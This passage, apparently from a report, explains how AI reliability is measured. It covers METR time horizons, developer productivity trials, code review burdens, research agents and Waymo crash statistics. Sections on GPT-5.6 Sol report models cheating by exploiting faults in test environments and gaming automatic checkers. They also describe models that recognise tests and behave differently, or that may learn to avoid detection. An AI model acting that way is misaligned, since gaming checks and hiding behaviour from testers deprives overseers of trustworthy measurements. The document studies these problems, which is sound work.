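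Reviewers who examined 2,000 visits were more likely to judge the diagnosis, notes and treatment plan appropriate when the officer had used the model. Reviewers also checked 1,000 of the model's most serious warnings and judged about 92% of them safe or mostly safe. The officers followed only 19.5% of these warnings completely and ignored 23.2%. The reviewers thought the officer's decision about whether to follow the advice was not justified in 71.6% of cases. Like the public in the Oxford study, these trained staff did not make full use of good advice.

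Google has tested its medical chatbot AMIE on real patients at a hospital in Boston. According to TechTarget's *Google AI chatbot performs well in primary care settings*, AMIE interviewed 98 people before their appointments while doctors watched and could step in. The doctors never had to stop a conversation for safety, though they found one hallucination and clarified medical points in five cases. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) notes that the study had no comparison group and that Google's parent company paid for it. Even with no safety stops in 98 conversations, up to about 3% of such conversations could need one, by the rule of three.

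## METR's time horizons: how success falls as tasks get longer

The chatbots in the Oxford trial only had to hold a short conversation, but an AI agent working on a long task has many more chances to make a mistake. If it gets each step right 99% of the time and cannot repair its errors, it will complete a 100-step task only about 37% of the time (0.99^100). METR, which also ran the study of patches and maintainers, measures how success falls as tasks get longer. It summarises each model's results as a time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human.

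### From human working time to a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. One task is to pick out the shell script (a file of commands for the operating system) from four file names, which takes a person about 3 seconds. Fixing the input files of a molecular simulation takes 9 minutes, and making a tool for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster takes 8 hours.

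To get these times, METR had professionals with about five years' experience attempt most of the tasks. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts. For two attempts, this is the square root of the product of their times, so one hour and four hours give a length of two hours. METR's researchers estimated the length of the 21 tasks that had no human times.

Each model then attempted each task about eight times, and a program marked every attempt as a success or a failure. From these results METR fits a logistic curve, which gives the probability of success on a task of length t as

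p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β)

Here h is the model's 50% time horizon, because p is one half when t equals h. The parameter β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Plotted against the logarithm of task length, p follows a falling S-shaped curve. METR finds the h and β that best match the model's successes and failures, then reads off the task lengths at which the curve crosses 50% and 80%.

In a note on the measure's limitations, METR (2026) explains that the time horizon describes how long tasks take people. It is often mistaken for the time an AI system can work on its own, but AI agents usually finish much faster than people.

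A model with a two-hour time horizon can also have a much higher or lower than 50% chance of success on a particular two-hour task. METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, reports that among tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The time horizon does not show which tasks belong to which group.

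### How fast the horizons have grown

Kwa and colleagues found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. OpenAI's GPT-2, from that year, had a horizon of 2 seconds. In January 2026 METR moved to a larger suite of 228 tasks and measured 14 models again. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives the results on both suites:

| Model | 50% horizon, original suite | 50% horizon, 2026 suite |
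|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 5.4 min | 3.5 min |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 min | 60 min |
| o3 | 1 h 34 min | 2 h 1 min |
| GPT-5 | 2 h 18 min | 3 h 34 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 5 h 20 min |

The new tasks lowered the time-horizon estimates for old models and raised them for recent ones, which makes progress look faster. For models released since 2023, the doubling time is 165 days on the original suite and 131 on the new one. For models released since 2024, the figures are 109 and 89 days. The doubling time since 2019 is still about 196 days, but METR had to use the old estimates for models from before 2023.

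In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake that had made its curves too shallow. The correction lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. Claude Opus 4.6 then had a horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes, according to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026). In May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, which had a horizon of at least 16 hours, and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

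### Ord's half-life

The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple explanation for why success falls with length. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, supposes that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, counted in human working time. Its chance of getting through the whole task then shrinks like a radioactive substance, and its 50% horizon H is its half-life. On a task of length t, its success rate is

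p = 0.5^(t/H)

An agent with a one-hour half-life completes half of its one-hour tasks, a quarter of its two-hour tasks and an eighth of its three-hour tasks. This is why an agent that can do a one-day job may fail at a two-day job, even if the longer job is just two one-day jobs. If the agent has a 50% chance of getting each day's work right, it has only a 25% chance of getting both days right.

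Ord suggests that long tasks consist of many subtasks and that failing any one of them means failing the whole task. The model would therefore fit an agent that seldom recovers from its mistakes. An agent that gets each part of a ten-part task right 93% of the time completes the task about 48% of the time. If someone checks each part and lets the agent redo it once after a failure, the chance of failing a given part drops from 7% to 0.49% (0.07²), and the agent completes the task about 95% of the time. This assumes that the checker catches every error and that the second attempt is independent of the first.

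### Claude Opus 4.5 at 80% and 99%

On METR's original suite, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. METR's announcement, reproduced in the LessWrong post *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50%-time horizon of around 4 hrs 49 mins*, gave a 95% confidence interval for the 50% horizon of 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes.

To find the horizon for a success rate p in Ord's model, solve p = 0.5^(t/H) for t:

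t = H × ln(p)/ln(0.5)

For 80%, the ratio of logarithms is 0.322, so the model predicts

289 × 0.322 ≈ 93 minutes

METR's figure was less than a third of that. For 99%, the ratio is 0.0145, and the predicted horizon is about 4.2 minutes.

The logistic curve has a second number, β, so it can match both of METR's horizons. Solving its equation for t gives

t = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

At 80%, the term in the first brackets is 1/0.8 − 1, or a quarter. Setting t to 27 minutes and h to 289 gives

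1/β = ln(289/27)/ln(4) ≈ 1.71

At 99%, the term in the first brackets is 1/99, and the horizon is

289 × (1/99)^1.71 ≈ 0.11 minutes

or about 7 seconds. The two formulas start from the same 50% horizon but give 99% horizons that differ by a factor of almost 40. They also disagree about long tasks:

| Task length | Success rate, Ord's model | Success rate, logistic curve |
|---|---|---|
| 7 seconds | over 99.9% | 99% |
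| 4 minutes | 99% | 92% |
| 27 minutes | 94% | 80% |
| 93 minutes | 80% | 66% |
| 4 h 49 min | 50% | 50% |
| 20 hours | 6% | 30% |

Neither 99% figure is a measurement. By the rule of three, a tester needs about 300 independent trials without a failure to show that the failure rate on tasks of a given length is below 1 in 100. METR's original suite had only 170 tasks across all lengths, and repeating a task does not count as testing a new one. METR explains that measuring a 99% horizon would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and that a few broken tasks could badly distort the result. For example, if the scoring program wrongly rejected the right answer to one task in 50, even a perfect agent would score 98%.

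Even the 80% figure is an estimate, which METR reads from a curve fitted to tasks of every length. Opus 4.5's actual success rate did not fall steadily as tasks got longer. According to the LessWrong discussion, it succeeded on about a quarter of the tasks that take people 2 to 4 hours but about half of those that take 4 to 16 hours. Many of the 2-to-4-hour tasks were about cybersecurity, so the subject may have mattered more than the length.

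### Evidence that the failure rate declines

Ord has since changed his mind about the constant failure rate, based on evidence from Hamilton (2026), who fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, a standard tool for studying how long machines or patients survive. The curve allows the failure rate to rise or fall as a task goes on, depending on a number called κ. The rate is constant when κ is 1, as in Ord's model, and falls when κ is below 1. Hamilton got a value below 1 for every AI model. The leading models had values between 0.6 and 0.9, compared with about 0.37 for people.

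In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord concludes from the consistency of this result that agents probably do not have a half-life. They do better than his model predicts on tasks longer than their 50% horizon and worse on shorter ones, which is the pattern Opus 4.5 showed at 80%.

Hamilton suggests that agents, and people even more so, may be overcoming problems as they go. But METR's data record whether an agent completed each task, not when it went wrong, so the declining failure rate could instead come from differences in task difficulty, a possibility Ord raised in his first paper. Suppose an agent has a half-life of ten hours on easy tasks and 30 minutes on hard ones, and meets equal numbers of each. It completes 59% of its one-hour tasks. If its overall failure rate were constant, it would complete 35% of its two-hour tasks. It actually completes 47%, because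 nearly all of those successes are on easy tasks, which get only slightly harder with length. The overall failure rate therefore appears to fall, even though it is constant within each kind of task.

Hamilton also compared the Weibull curve with METR's logistic one. Each curve was the better fit for seven of the language models, and a combined analysis slightly favoured the logistic curve. The two curves agree closely for success rates between about 20% and 80%, where most of the evidence is, but diverge outside that range. Ord reports that the Weibull curve puts the 99% horizon at a twentieth of the logistic estimate, and calls horizons at this level "deeply uncertain". Hamilton estimates that telling the curves apart at very low failure rates would take more than 10,000 to 20,000 tasks.

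### Arguments about the 50% threshold

METR chose a 50% success rate because it is the easiest level to estimate. Near 50%, testers see plenty of successes and failures, while near 99% they may see no failures at all and have to rely on the assumed shape of the curve. Critics often object that nobody would employ a worker who fails at half their tasks, and Ord notes that useful work may require success rates of 80%, 99% or even 99.9999%.

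The human professionals succeeded in 286 of their 558 attempts (51%) on the two task collections that contain nearly all the longer tasks. A 50% success rate is therefore not obviously poor on these tasks. However, these attempts do not show how often professionals fail at work, where they can ask a colleague or take another day.

METR's other reply is that the threshold makes little difference to the trend. Kwa and colleagues found that horizons doubled every 207 days at 50% success and every 204 days at 80%, although the 80% horizons were four to six times shorter. METR expects horizons at higher success rates to grow at a similar pace. Opus 4.5 at first seemed to weaken this reply. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI model whose results METR had published a month earlier, had a 50% horizon of under three hours and an 80% horizon of 32 minutes. Opus 4.5's 50% horizon was two thirds longer, but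 its 80% horizon was slightly shorter. METR's later figures for Opus 4.6 imply an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes on the new suite, so either growth in the 80% horizon stalled only briefly or the apparent stall was noise.

Even if all horizons grow at the same pace, a buyer cannot know how long to wait for 99% reliability, because the answer depends on a part of the curve that nobody has measured. In Ord's original model, the 99% horizon is about 1/70 of the 50% horizon, a gap of roughly six doublings. At seven months per doubling, an agent's 99% horizon would reach today's 50% horizon after about three and a half years. With the logistic curve for Opus 4.5, the gap is more than 11 doublings, or about six and a half years. At the faster pace since 2024, the waits would be about one and a half years and under three years, respectively.

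The 50% figure also depends on how well a model does on easy tasks. When METR changed Opus 4.6's results so that it succeeded every time on tasks shorter than 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, although its performance had only improved. A few failures on very easy tasks make the logistic curve slope gently, so it falls below 80% early but stays above 50% for longer. Fitting other reasonable curves lowers recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raises their 80% horizons by up to 100%.

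Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, criticise the assumption that a task's difficulty for an AI rises steadily with the logarithm of its length. The two Berkeley statisticians estimated the shape of the relationship from the data and found that 30-minute tasks were hardly more difficult for AI systems than 2-minute tasks. Raising a model's horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Their curves predicted results on tasks left out of the fitting better than METR's did.

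Nguyen and Fithian do not challenge the exponential growth itself. When they estimated each model's general ability on a comparable scale, without converting it into human time, the result was almost identical to METR's plot. This is good evidence that the models improved rapidly on these tasks, but the number of hours assigned to each model is less certain.

### Too few long tasks

Another objection is that very few tasks determine the headline numbers. The LessWrong post *How to game the METR plot* points out that most of 2025's progress happened in the one-to-four-hour range, where the original suite had only 14 tasks. Their topics were public, so an AI company could improve its score by training on similar material, even without meaning to. One commenter agreed that the measurements were noisy and easy to game, but thought the conclusion of exponential progress was hard to attack.

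To test part of this worry, METR left out the roughly 15% of tasks that are public. Most models' 50% horizons changed by only 5% to 10%, but Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all the drop came from a handful of machine-learning problems on which the model had done very well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised them. METR suspects the drop just reflects how much a few tasks can change the result.

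METR's new suite has 31 tasks of eight hours or longer, up from 14, but none over 30 hours. When a model succeeds on most of the longest tasks, METR has little data on where the model's success rate drops to 50% and has to extend the curve beyond the data. Timing people on tasks that take weeks would also be expensive. METR has human times for only 5 of the 31 long tasks and uses estimates for the others.

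Those estimates are rough. METR found that 80% of them were within a factor of four of the true length, so a task estimated at eight hours could easily take a person two hours or 32. Overestimated tasks will be especially common among those with the longest estimates. METR calculates that correcting for errors in task length might lower the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 by 25% to 40%, but says the correction is very uncertain. Even a 40% cut would leave the horizon at about seven hours, far above that of any model from early 2025.

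### Clean tasks and ordinary work

METR's tasks come with complete instructions, need no cooperation with other people, and have a result that a program can score. Epoch AI's *Where is my ten minute AGI?* asks why AI that can do hour-long tasks has not automated more ordinary work, since most emails take less than an hour to write. But an email can depend on years of dealings with the recipient, and no program can check whether its tone is right.

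Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 signs of "messiness", such as a changing environment or limited resources. Models did worse on messier tasks than on cleaner ones of the same length, but improved at a similar rate on both. The researchers warn that even the messier tasks in the suite may be too clean to represent real work.

How long a task takes also depends on how well the person knows the project. METR's test-takers had the instructions but no history with the project, like a new freelancer. When METR tested some repairs to its own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code, and the AI agents' success matched the contractors' times better than the maintainers'. If the same ratio held elsewhere, a task that is eight hours long by METR's measure could take someone who knows the project about half an hour to an hour and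 a half.

Horizons also differ by type of task. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the method to other benchmarks and found that horizons for operating a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software and reasoning tasks. The shorter horizons were growing about as fast, but the data were noisier. A company that wants an agent to fill in forms on a website therefore cannot rely on the agent's horizon for writing code.

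### Three results for GPT-5.6 Sol

Testers also have to decide what counts as a success in each of these measurements. METR counts an attempt as cheating if the model raises its score by exploiting a fault in the test environment or using a strategy the task forbids. The agents in the Princeton study that looked up the answers on a website did something similar. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated with its standard scaffold.

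METR normally counts attempts in which the model cheated as failures, which gave GPT-5.6 Sol a 50% horizon of 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. Counting those attempts as successes raised the horizon to more than 270 hours. Discarding them gave 71 hours, but the interval widened to between 13 and 11,400 hours because some of the most informative long tasks had no data left.

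Counting a cheating attempt as a failure is right for measuring reliability, because the attempt did not do the work requested. But the model may have been able to do the task honestly, in which case the 11.3-hour time horizon understates its capability. Counting cheating as success would credit the model with work it did not do. Discarding those attempts would also make the model look better than it is if it cheats mostly on the tasks it finds hardest.

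METR does not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. It judged that the model was not far beyond its competitors, based on the long-term trend and on other benchmark results supplied by OpenAI. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* compares the 11.3-hour figure with earlier results and places the model about level with Opus 4.6 and below Mythos, but that ranking depends on METR having caught the cheating. OpenAI had the right to review METR's post before publication, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

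METR notes that the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats. Training may also encourage cheating, because developers reward models for results that an automatic checker accepts, and a model can learn to satisfy the checker when that is easier than doing the task. In a company's own software, such a model could write code that passes the tests but leaves the bug in place. The SWE-bench maintainers rejected some patches for this reason, although nobody showed that those models had targeted the tests.

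### Models that recognise a test

A model can also recognise that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and behave differently as a result. In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, reported that the rate of evaluation awareness rose from 2% to 20.6% during one experimental OpenAI training run. One run does not show how common evaluation awareness is in products, and a model that recognises a test may still behave as usual. Researchers often look for signs of awareness in a model's written reasoning, and could therefore miss some cases, because a model could recognise a test without mentioning it there.

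Suppose a model breaks a safety rule in 2% of ordinary uses, but in only 0.1% of tests that it recognises. If it recognises 20.6% of the tests, testers will measure a rate of

0.206 × 0.1% + 0.794 × 2% ≈ 1.6%

which is slightly too low. If it recognises 90% of them, they will measure 0.29%, about a seventh of the true rate. More tests of the same kind would make that wrong figure more precise without bringing it closer to 2%.

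METR's June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol is newer evidence that the problem persists. METR observed "substantial situational awareness" in the model, which reasoned about its test environment. METR did not publish a rate, so this finding can't be compared directly with the 20.6%.

METR was nevertheless somewhat reassured by how visible GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehavior was. OpenAI had avoided training the model's written reasoning to look good, monitored the model's use inside the company, and told METR about incidents it found. METR reasoned that if such obvious faults were being found, more dangerous tendencies probably would be too.

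By the same reasoning, if a later model shows far less misbehaviour, its developers may have fixed the problem or the model may have learned to avoid detection. METR says such a result could make it more worried, and that testers cannot tell which explanation is right from an ordinary evaluation before release. To find out, outside testers would need deep access to the company's internal systems.

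## Software developers: what changed in measured output

Coding benchmarks and time horizons measure how well a model does on tasks that someone has already specified and a program can score. Companies that pay for AI coding tools want to know whether their developers get more useful work done, which also depends on how long the developers spend checking and repairing the model's code. Researchers have studied this by timing developers and by counting what they produce, and the two methods have given very different results.

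### METR's randomised trial

The first careful timing study used AI models from early 2025, so it is now mainly of historical interest. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) conducted it for METR and reported it in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. They recruited 16 developers who had an average of five years' experience with the large open-source projects they worked on. Each developer listed real bug reports and feature requests to work on, and these tasks took two hours on average. A simulated coin flip decided whether the developer could use AI for each of the 246 tasks. Most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

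The coin flip prevented developers from saving the easy tasks for AI. They also defined each task beforehand, so generating more lines of code with AI could not by itself make them look more productive.

Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The developers had predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, and after the study they still believed it had saved them 20%. Experts in economics and machine learning had predicted cuts of 39% and 38%, respectively.

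The developers predicted fairly well which tasks would take longest, so their mistake was specifically about AI. Some said that working with AI took less effort, which may have made the work feel faster. Their mistake is a reason to be careful with surveys. O'Reilly's *coding was never a bottleneck* reports that Anthropic's own engineers estimated a 50% productivity gain in late 2025, but a self-estimate like this could be far off.

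Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded about half the time on METR test tasks that take people about an hour, so it could do some useful coding. But developers in the trial accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to its code. The developers already knew their projects well, which left less for a model to add. Becker and colleagues warned that their result might not apply to new projects, unfamiliar code or later models.

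### Why the follow-up was hard to interpret

METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools. It had 57 developers, including ten from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. The returning developers took 18% less time on tasks with AI (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the new ones took 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, and METR considers the data only very weak evidence about the size of any speedup.

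The main problem was that many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had not submitted tasks they did not want to do by hand. One developer said he avoided submitting tasks that would take him 20 hours but that AI could finish in two.

Suppose a developer has ten tasks of equal length, and AI saves 10% of the time on seven of them and 80% on the other three. The average saving across all ten is 31%. If the developer submits only the first seven, the trial will measure 10%, even though the coin flips are fair.

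METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put off more people. Some participants found it hard to report their hours because they worked on something else while an agent was running. METR believes AI was speeding developers up by early 2026, probably by more than the trial measured. An outside reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), estimated a speedup of about 20%, using assumptions chosen to favour a high figure.

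### One company's attempt to double its output

Counting output doesn't require persuading anyone to give up AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose chief technology officer set a target in June 2025 for engineers to double the number of pull requests they merged each month within a year. The data covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 before the target to 44.3, or 2.09 times as many.

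Other changes at the company could have caused part of that rise, and keen users of AI were already more productive than their coworkers. He and his colleagues therefore measured how much each developer's output changed after they started using AI, relative to the change over the same months among coworkers whose AI use stayed the same. If a developer goes from 20 pull requests a month to 30 while those coworkers go from 20 to 24, the estimated effect of AI is to multiply the developer's output by 1.5/1.2, or 1.25.

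By this method, AI had raised output to 1.46 times its earlier level by April 2026. The gain was about 12% when a developer first used AI and grew with further use. But developers were not randomly assigned to use AI, and the estimate depends on the method. Averaged over the months after adoption, the effect was 42% in the simplest analysis. Two methods designed to account for developers adopting AI at different times gave 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the 5% level.

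He and colleagues found no sign that developers split their work into smaller pull requests, as they might if they knew their employer was counting them. The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, but AI code can be wordy, so this doesn't prove that each one accomplished more. Developers also worked about one extra day a month, which explains at most a fifth of the gain.

The share of pull requests that developers merged fell from 91% to 85%. The share that reverted (undid) an earlier change stayed flat or fell slightly, which is some evidence against a sudden drop in quality. But developers don't revert mistakes they haven't noticed, and the researchers had no data on outages or on how hard the new code will be to maintain. Bug fixes per developer rose faster than pull requests overall, and the researchers could not tell whether the bugs were old or came from the new AI-written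 code.

The company offered unlimited AI tools and had many new projects, so He and colleagues treat their result as an upper bound rather than an industry average. Adopting AI raised output by 44% in code repositories created since 2022, but the 12% increase in older ones was not statistically significant. This pattern fits METR's first trial, whose developers worked on mature projects.

### From code to released software

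A pull request is only one step towards software that somebody uses. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 GitHub developers through the later steps. They combined public activity with Microsoft's records of who used its AI tools, and matched each new user of a tool with a developer who had been similarly active on the same date one year earlier, because a comparison group from the same year might have included people whose AI use went undetected.

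The study measured the effect of three kinds of tool: autocomplete, which suggests code as the developer types; agents that work alongside the developer; and agents that work alone until they have finished. The table shows their combined effect 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. A commit is a recorded set of changes, and a release is a version that the developers publish for others to use.

| What the researchers counted | Output compared with before |
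|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Commits rose by an estimated 180% and releases by only 30%. Both figures are sums of estimates from different groups of developers, so the researchers did not observe a 180% rise in any one group. For commits, autocomplete contributed 36 percentage points, agents working alongside developers 109, and agents working alone 34. The autocomplete estimate comes from people who adopted it in 2022.

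The percentages are also averages of each developer's gain, and the least active developers gained most. If one developer goes from 1 commit to 2 and another from 100 to 110, their average gain is 55%, but their total output rises by only 11%.

People who take up a new tool may just be starting a busy period. To check this, the researchers applied the same method to Docker, a non-AI tool for packaging software. Docker users' commits were up only 23% after the initial surge, so busy periods are unlikely to explain most of the effect of AI. However, the developers were compared with a group from the previous year, so other changes between the two years could have affected the result.

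Demirer and colleagues explain the small rise in releases with a model in which each stage combines the output of the previous one with human effort. Suppose AI multiplies the output of one stage by A while people put the same effort into the next. With the values that best fit the autocomplete data, the output of the next stage is multiplied by

(0.75 × A^−3 + 0.25)^(−1/3)

Autocomplete raised lines of code to 3.28 times their earlier level, so the formula predicts 1.54 times as many changed files, close to the measured 1.51. Even if lines of code grew without limit, the prediction would approach only 1.59 times as many changed files, because extra code is of little use if nobody has time to assemble and review it.

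The researchers chose the formula's values to fit the same data, so the close match is not an independent test. The formula also fails for agents that work alongside developers. These agents raised the number of changed files to 2.87 times its earlier level, well above the supposed limit, probably because they also do some of the later work. If agents take over more of that later work, the gap between code and releases could narrow.

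A count of releases misses improvements too. A release with fifty new features counts the same as one with a single feature, and a large project may take longer than 30 weeks to publish. The data also exclude software that companies keep private. Demirer and colleagues checked whether people were using the new software. The number of new iPhone apps rose from 30,000–50,000 a month to about 100,000 by April 2026, but the total number of ratings each month's new apps received in their first three months did not increase. The researchers cannot tell whether the extra apps were poor or users never found them.

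### The cost of checking

Writing code faster saves time only if checking and repairing it does not use up the saving. Suppose a task takes a developer 60 minutes by hand. With AI, she spends 10 minutes describing it and 20 minutes reviewing the result. If the code contains a serious error, she needs another 40 minutes to repair it. At an error rate of e, the average time in minutes is

30 + 40e

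if her review catches every error. If she skips the review, each error reaches the users and takes five hours to trace and repair, so the average is

10 + 300e

| Error rate | By hand | AI with review | AI without review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 60 min | 31 min | 16 min |
| 5% | 60 min | 32 min | 25 min |
| 10% | 60 min | 34 min | 40 min |
| 20% | 60 min | 38 min | 70 min |
| 50% | 60 min | 50 min | 160 min |

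Skipping the review is faster if the error rate is below about 8%. If an error takes 50 hours to deal with instead of five, the rate has to be below 0.7%. The developer can't safely stop checking until she knows the error rate, and she can learn it only by checking a good sample of the code or waiting for the code to fail.

Review time can matter more than the error rate. If reviewing the AI's code takes as long as the AI saves in writing it, the developer gains nothing, even if the code is always right. In METR's first trial, developers spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output. For a task that takes 100 minutes without AI and 119 with it, that is about 11 minutes, which is substantial but does not explain the whole 19-minute slowdown.

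At the company that He and colleagues studied, much of the extra work fell on reviewers. Pull requests rose to 3.1 times their earlier number but reviewers to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The company responded by having AI do more of the reviewing. The share of pull requests that a human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with written comments from a human fell from 39% to 21%. Because the total had also tripled, the number that no human reviewed rose roughly ninefold.

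Other data also show people struggling to keep up. According to the review article *Vibe Coding* (2026), records from 22,000 developers show that review time, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request grew several times faster than individual output. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that people in open-source AI projects reviewed about 80% of pull requests without signs of AI use. The rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for pull requests with such signs, but weighting the figures by contributor eliminates this gap. For developers running fleets of agents, the rate was already only about 50% before they had agents, and it then fell below 30%.

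The revert rate may have stayed stable because the company dropped reviews that rarely found anything, or because AI reviewers catch the same problems. In either case, less human review is not necessarily a mistake. But the rate may also be stable because some defects have not yet been found. The SWE-bench maintainers' rejections showed that code can pass the automatic tests and still be unacceptable.

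### Research agents that could do the engineering

Agents can now complete large projects with little supervision when a program can score the result. For example, they have beaten human experts at speeding up the training of a small language model. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when no program can score the result. The team, which includes several of the Princeton reliability researchers, took the research questions from two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days and $3,000 of model use to answer each question and write a paper, which one of the original paper's authors then graded.

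The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing set-ups and ran hundreds of experiments. People stepped in only to fix a bug in the scaffold, extend the deadline by a day and ask for clearer writing. In a survey of some of the study's co-authors before the experiments, nine of the 11 who answered the relevant question expected the agents to get stuck in technical errors.

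The original authors nevertheless rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. Both agents started with reasonable ideas, similar to the authors' own, but dropped the most ambitious ones after small, weak experiments. One planned to spend at least 36 hours exploring three methods but settled on one after five. The other tried a few signals that did not work and concluded that no working signal existed. Each agent spent less than half of its budget for model use.

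Two papers are a very small sample. The graders also knew that an AI had written them, and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Repeating one of the questions with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software produced much the same failures, so the first model and its software were probably not the only cause.

The experiment also shows how much work checking can take when it requires judgment. Each grader had already spent months on the question and could see which faults were fatal. The agents had AI reviewers, including a copy of the model that saw only the finished paper. This reviewer never recommended acceptance and raised many of the same objections as the human graders, but it mixed them with minor complaints. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats instead of changing their experiments.

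If AI reviewers can tell good research from bad, developers could use them to train better research agents and to spare human experts much of the checking. Kirgis and colleagues could not test whether AI reviewers can tell the difference, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well.

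## Driverless cars: showing reliability by miles driven

Grading the research agents' papers took experts who had spent months on the question, but almost anyone can recognise a car crash. Driverless cars offer a rare chance to count an AI system's failures in use and compare them with people's. The software that drives these cars, like a language model, relies on neural networks whose parameters nobody can check against a specification. Waymo, a robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, has published the largest record of this kind.

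### How many miles it takes

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, worked out for the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, how far driverless cars would have to travel to demonstrate their safety. In 2013 Americans drove nearly 3 trillion miles and 32,719 people died in crashes, a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that a car is no worse than this takes

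3 ÷ 1.09 × 100 million ≈ 275 million miles

without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years. Showing that a car is better than human drivers usually takes much longer. The last column gives the miles needed for an 80% chance of detecting a 20% improvement.

| Outcome | Human rate per 100 million miles | Failure-free miles to match it | Miles to show a 20% improvement |
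|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 1.09 | 275 million | 11 billion |
| Reported injuries | 77 | 3.9 million | 161 million |
| Reported crashes | 190 | 1.6 million | 65 million |

A car that is far safer than people needs fewer miles to prove it. If it had 80% fewer deaths per mile than human drivers, it would have about a 55% chance of completing 275 million miles without a death. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) also objects that estimates in the billions of miles rely on the bell curve, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. The 275 million figure does not depend on that curve.

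Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not "drive their way to safety" before putting the cars on sale. In an email discussion, the safety researcher Lorenzo Strigini (2025, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*) points out that this differs from judging a fleet already in service, which he compares to how regulators can review the accident records of airliners. Waymo now has more than 4,000 cars in 15 US cities, according to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*, so it covers in weeks what the imaginary fleet of 100 would cover in a year.

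### Waymo's crash record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. The company compares its crashes with the number average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places. It counts every crash in which a Waymo car and another road user or object touched, whoever was at fault, unless the Waymo car was parked in a valid space.

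| Outcome | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Airbag in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Injured pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% | 84% to 97% |

The intervals are calculated from the crash counts with the exact Poisson method, a standard way to allow for chance in counts of rare events. The calculation ignores uncertainty in the figures for human drivers, so the intervals are somewhat too narrow.

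Three serious crashes is a small number, and it could be too low because Waymo takes severity from police reports and marks a case as unknown if it cannot get the report in time. Even with three more serious crashes, the reduction would still be about 90%.

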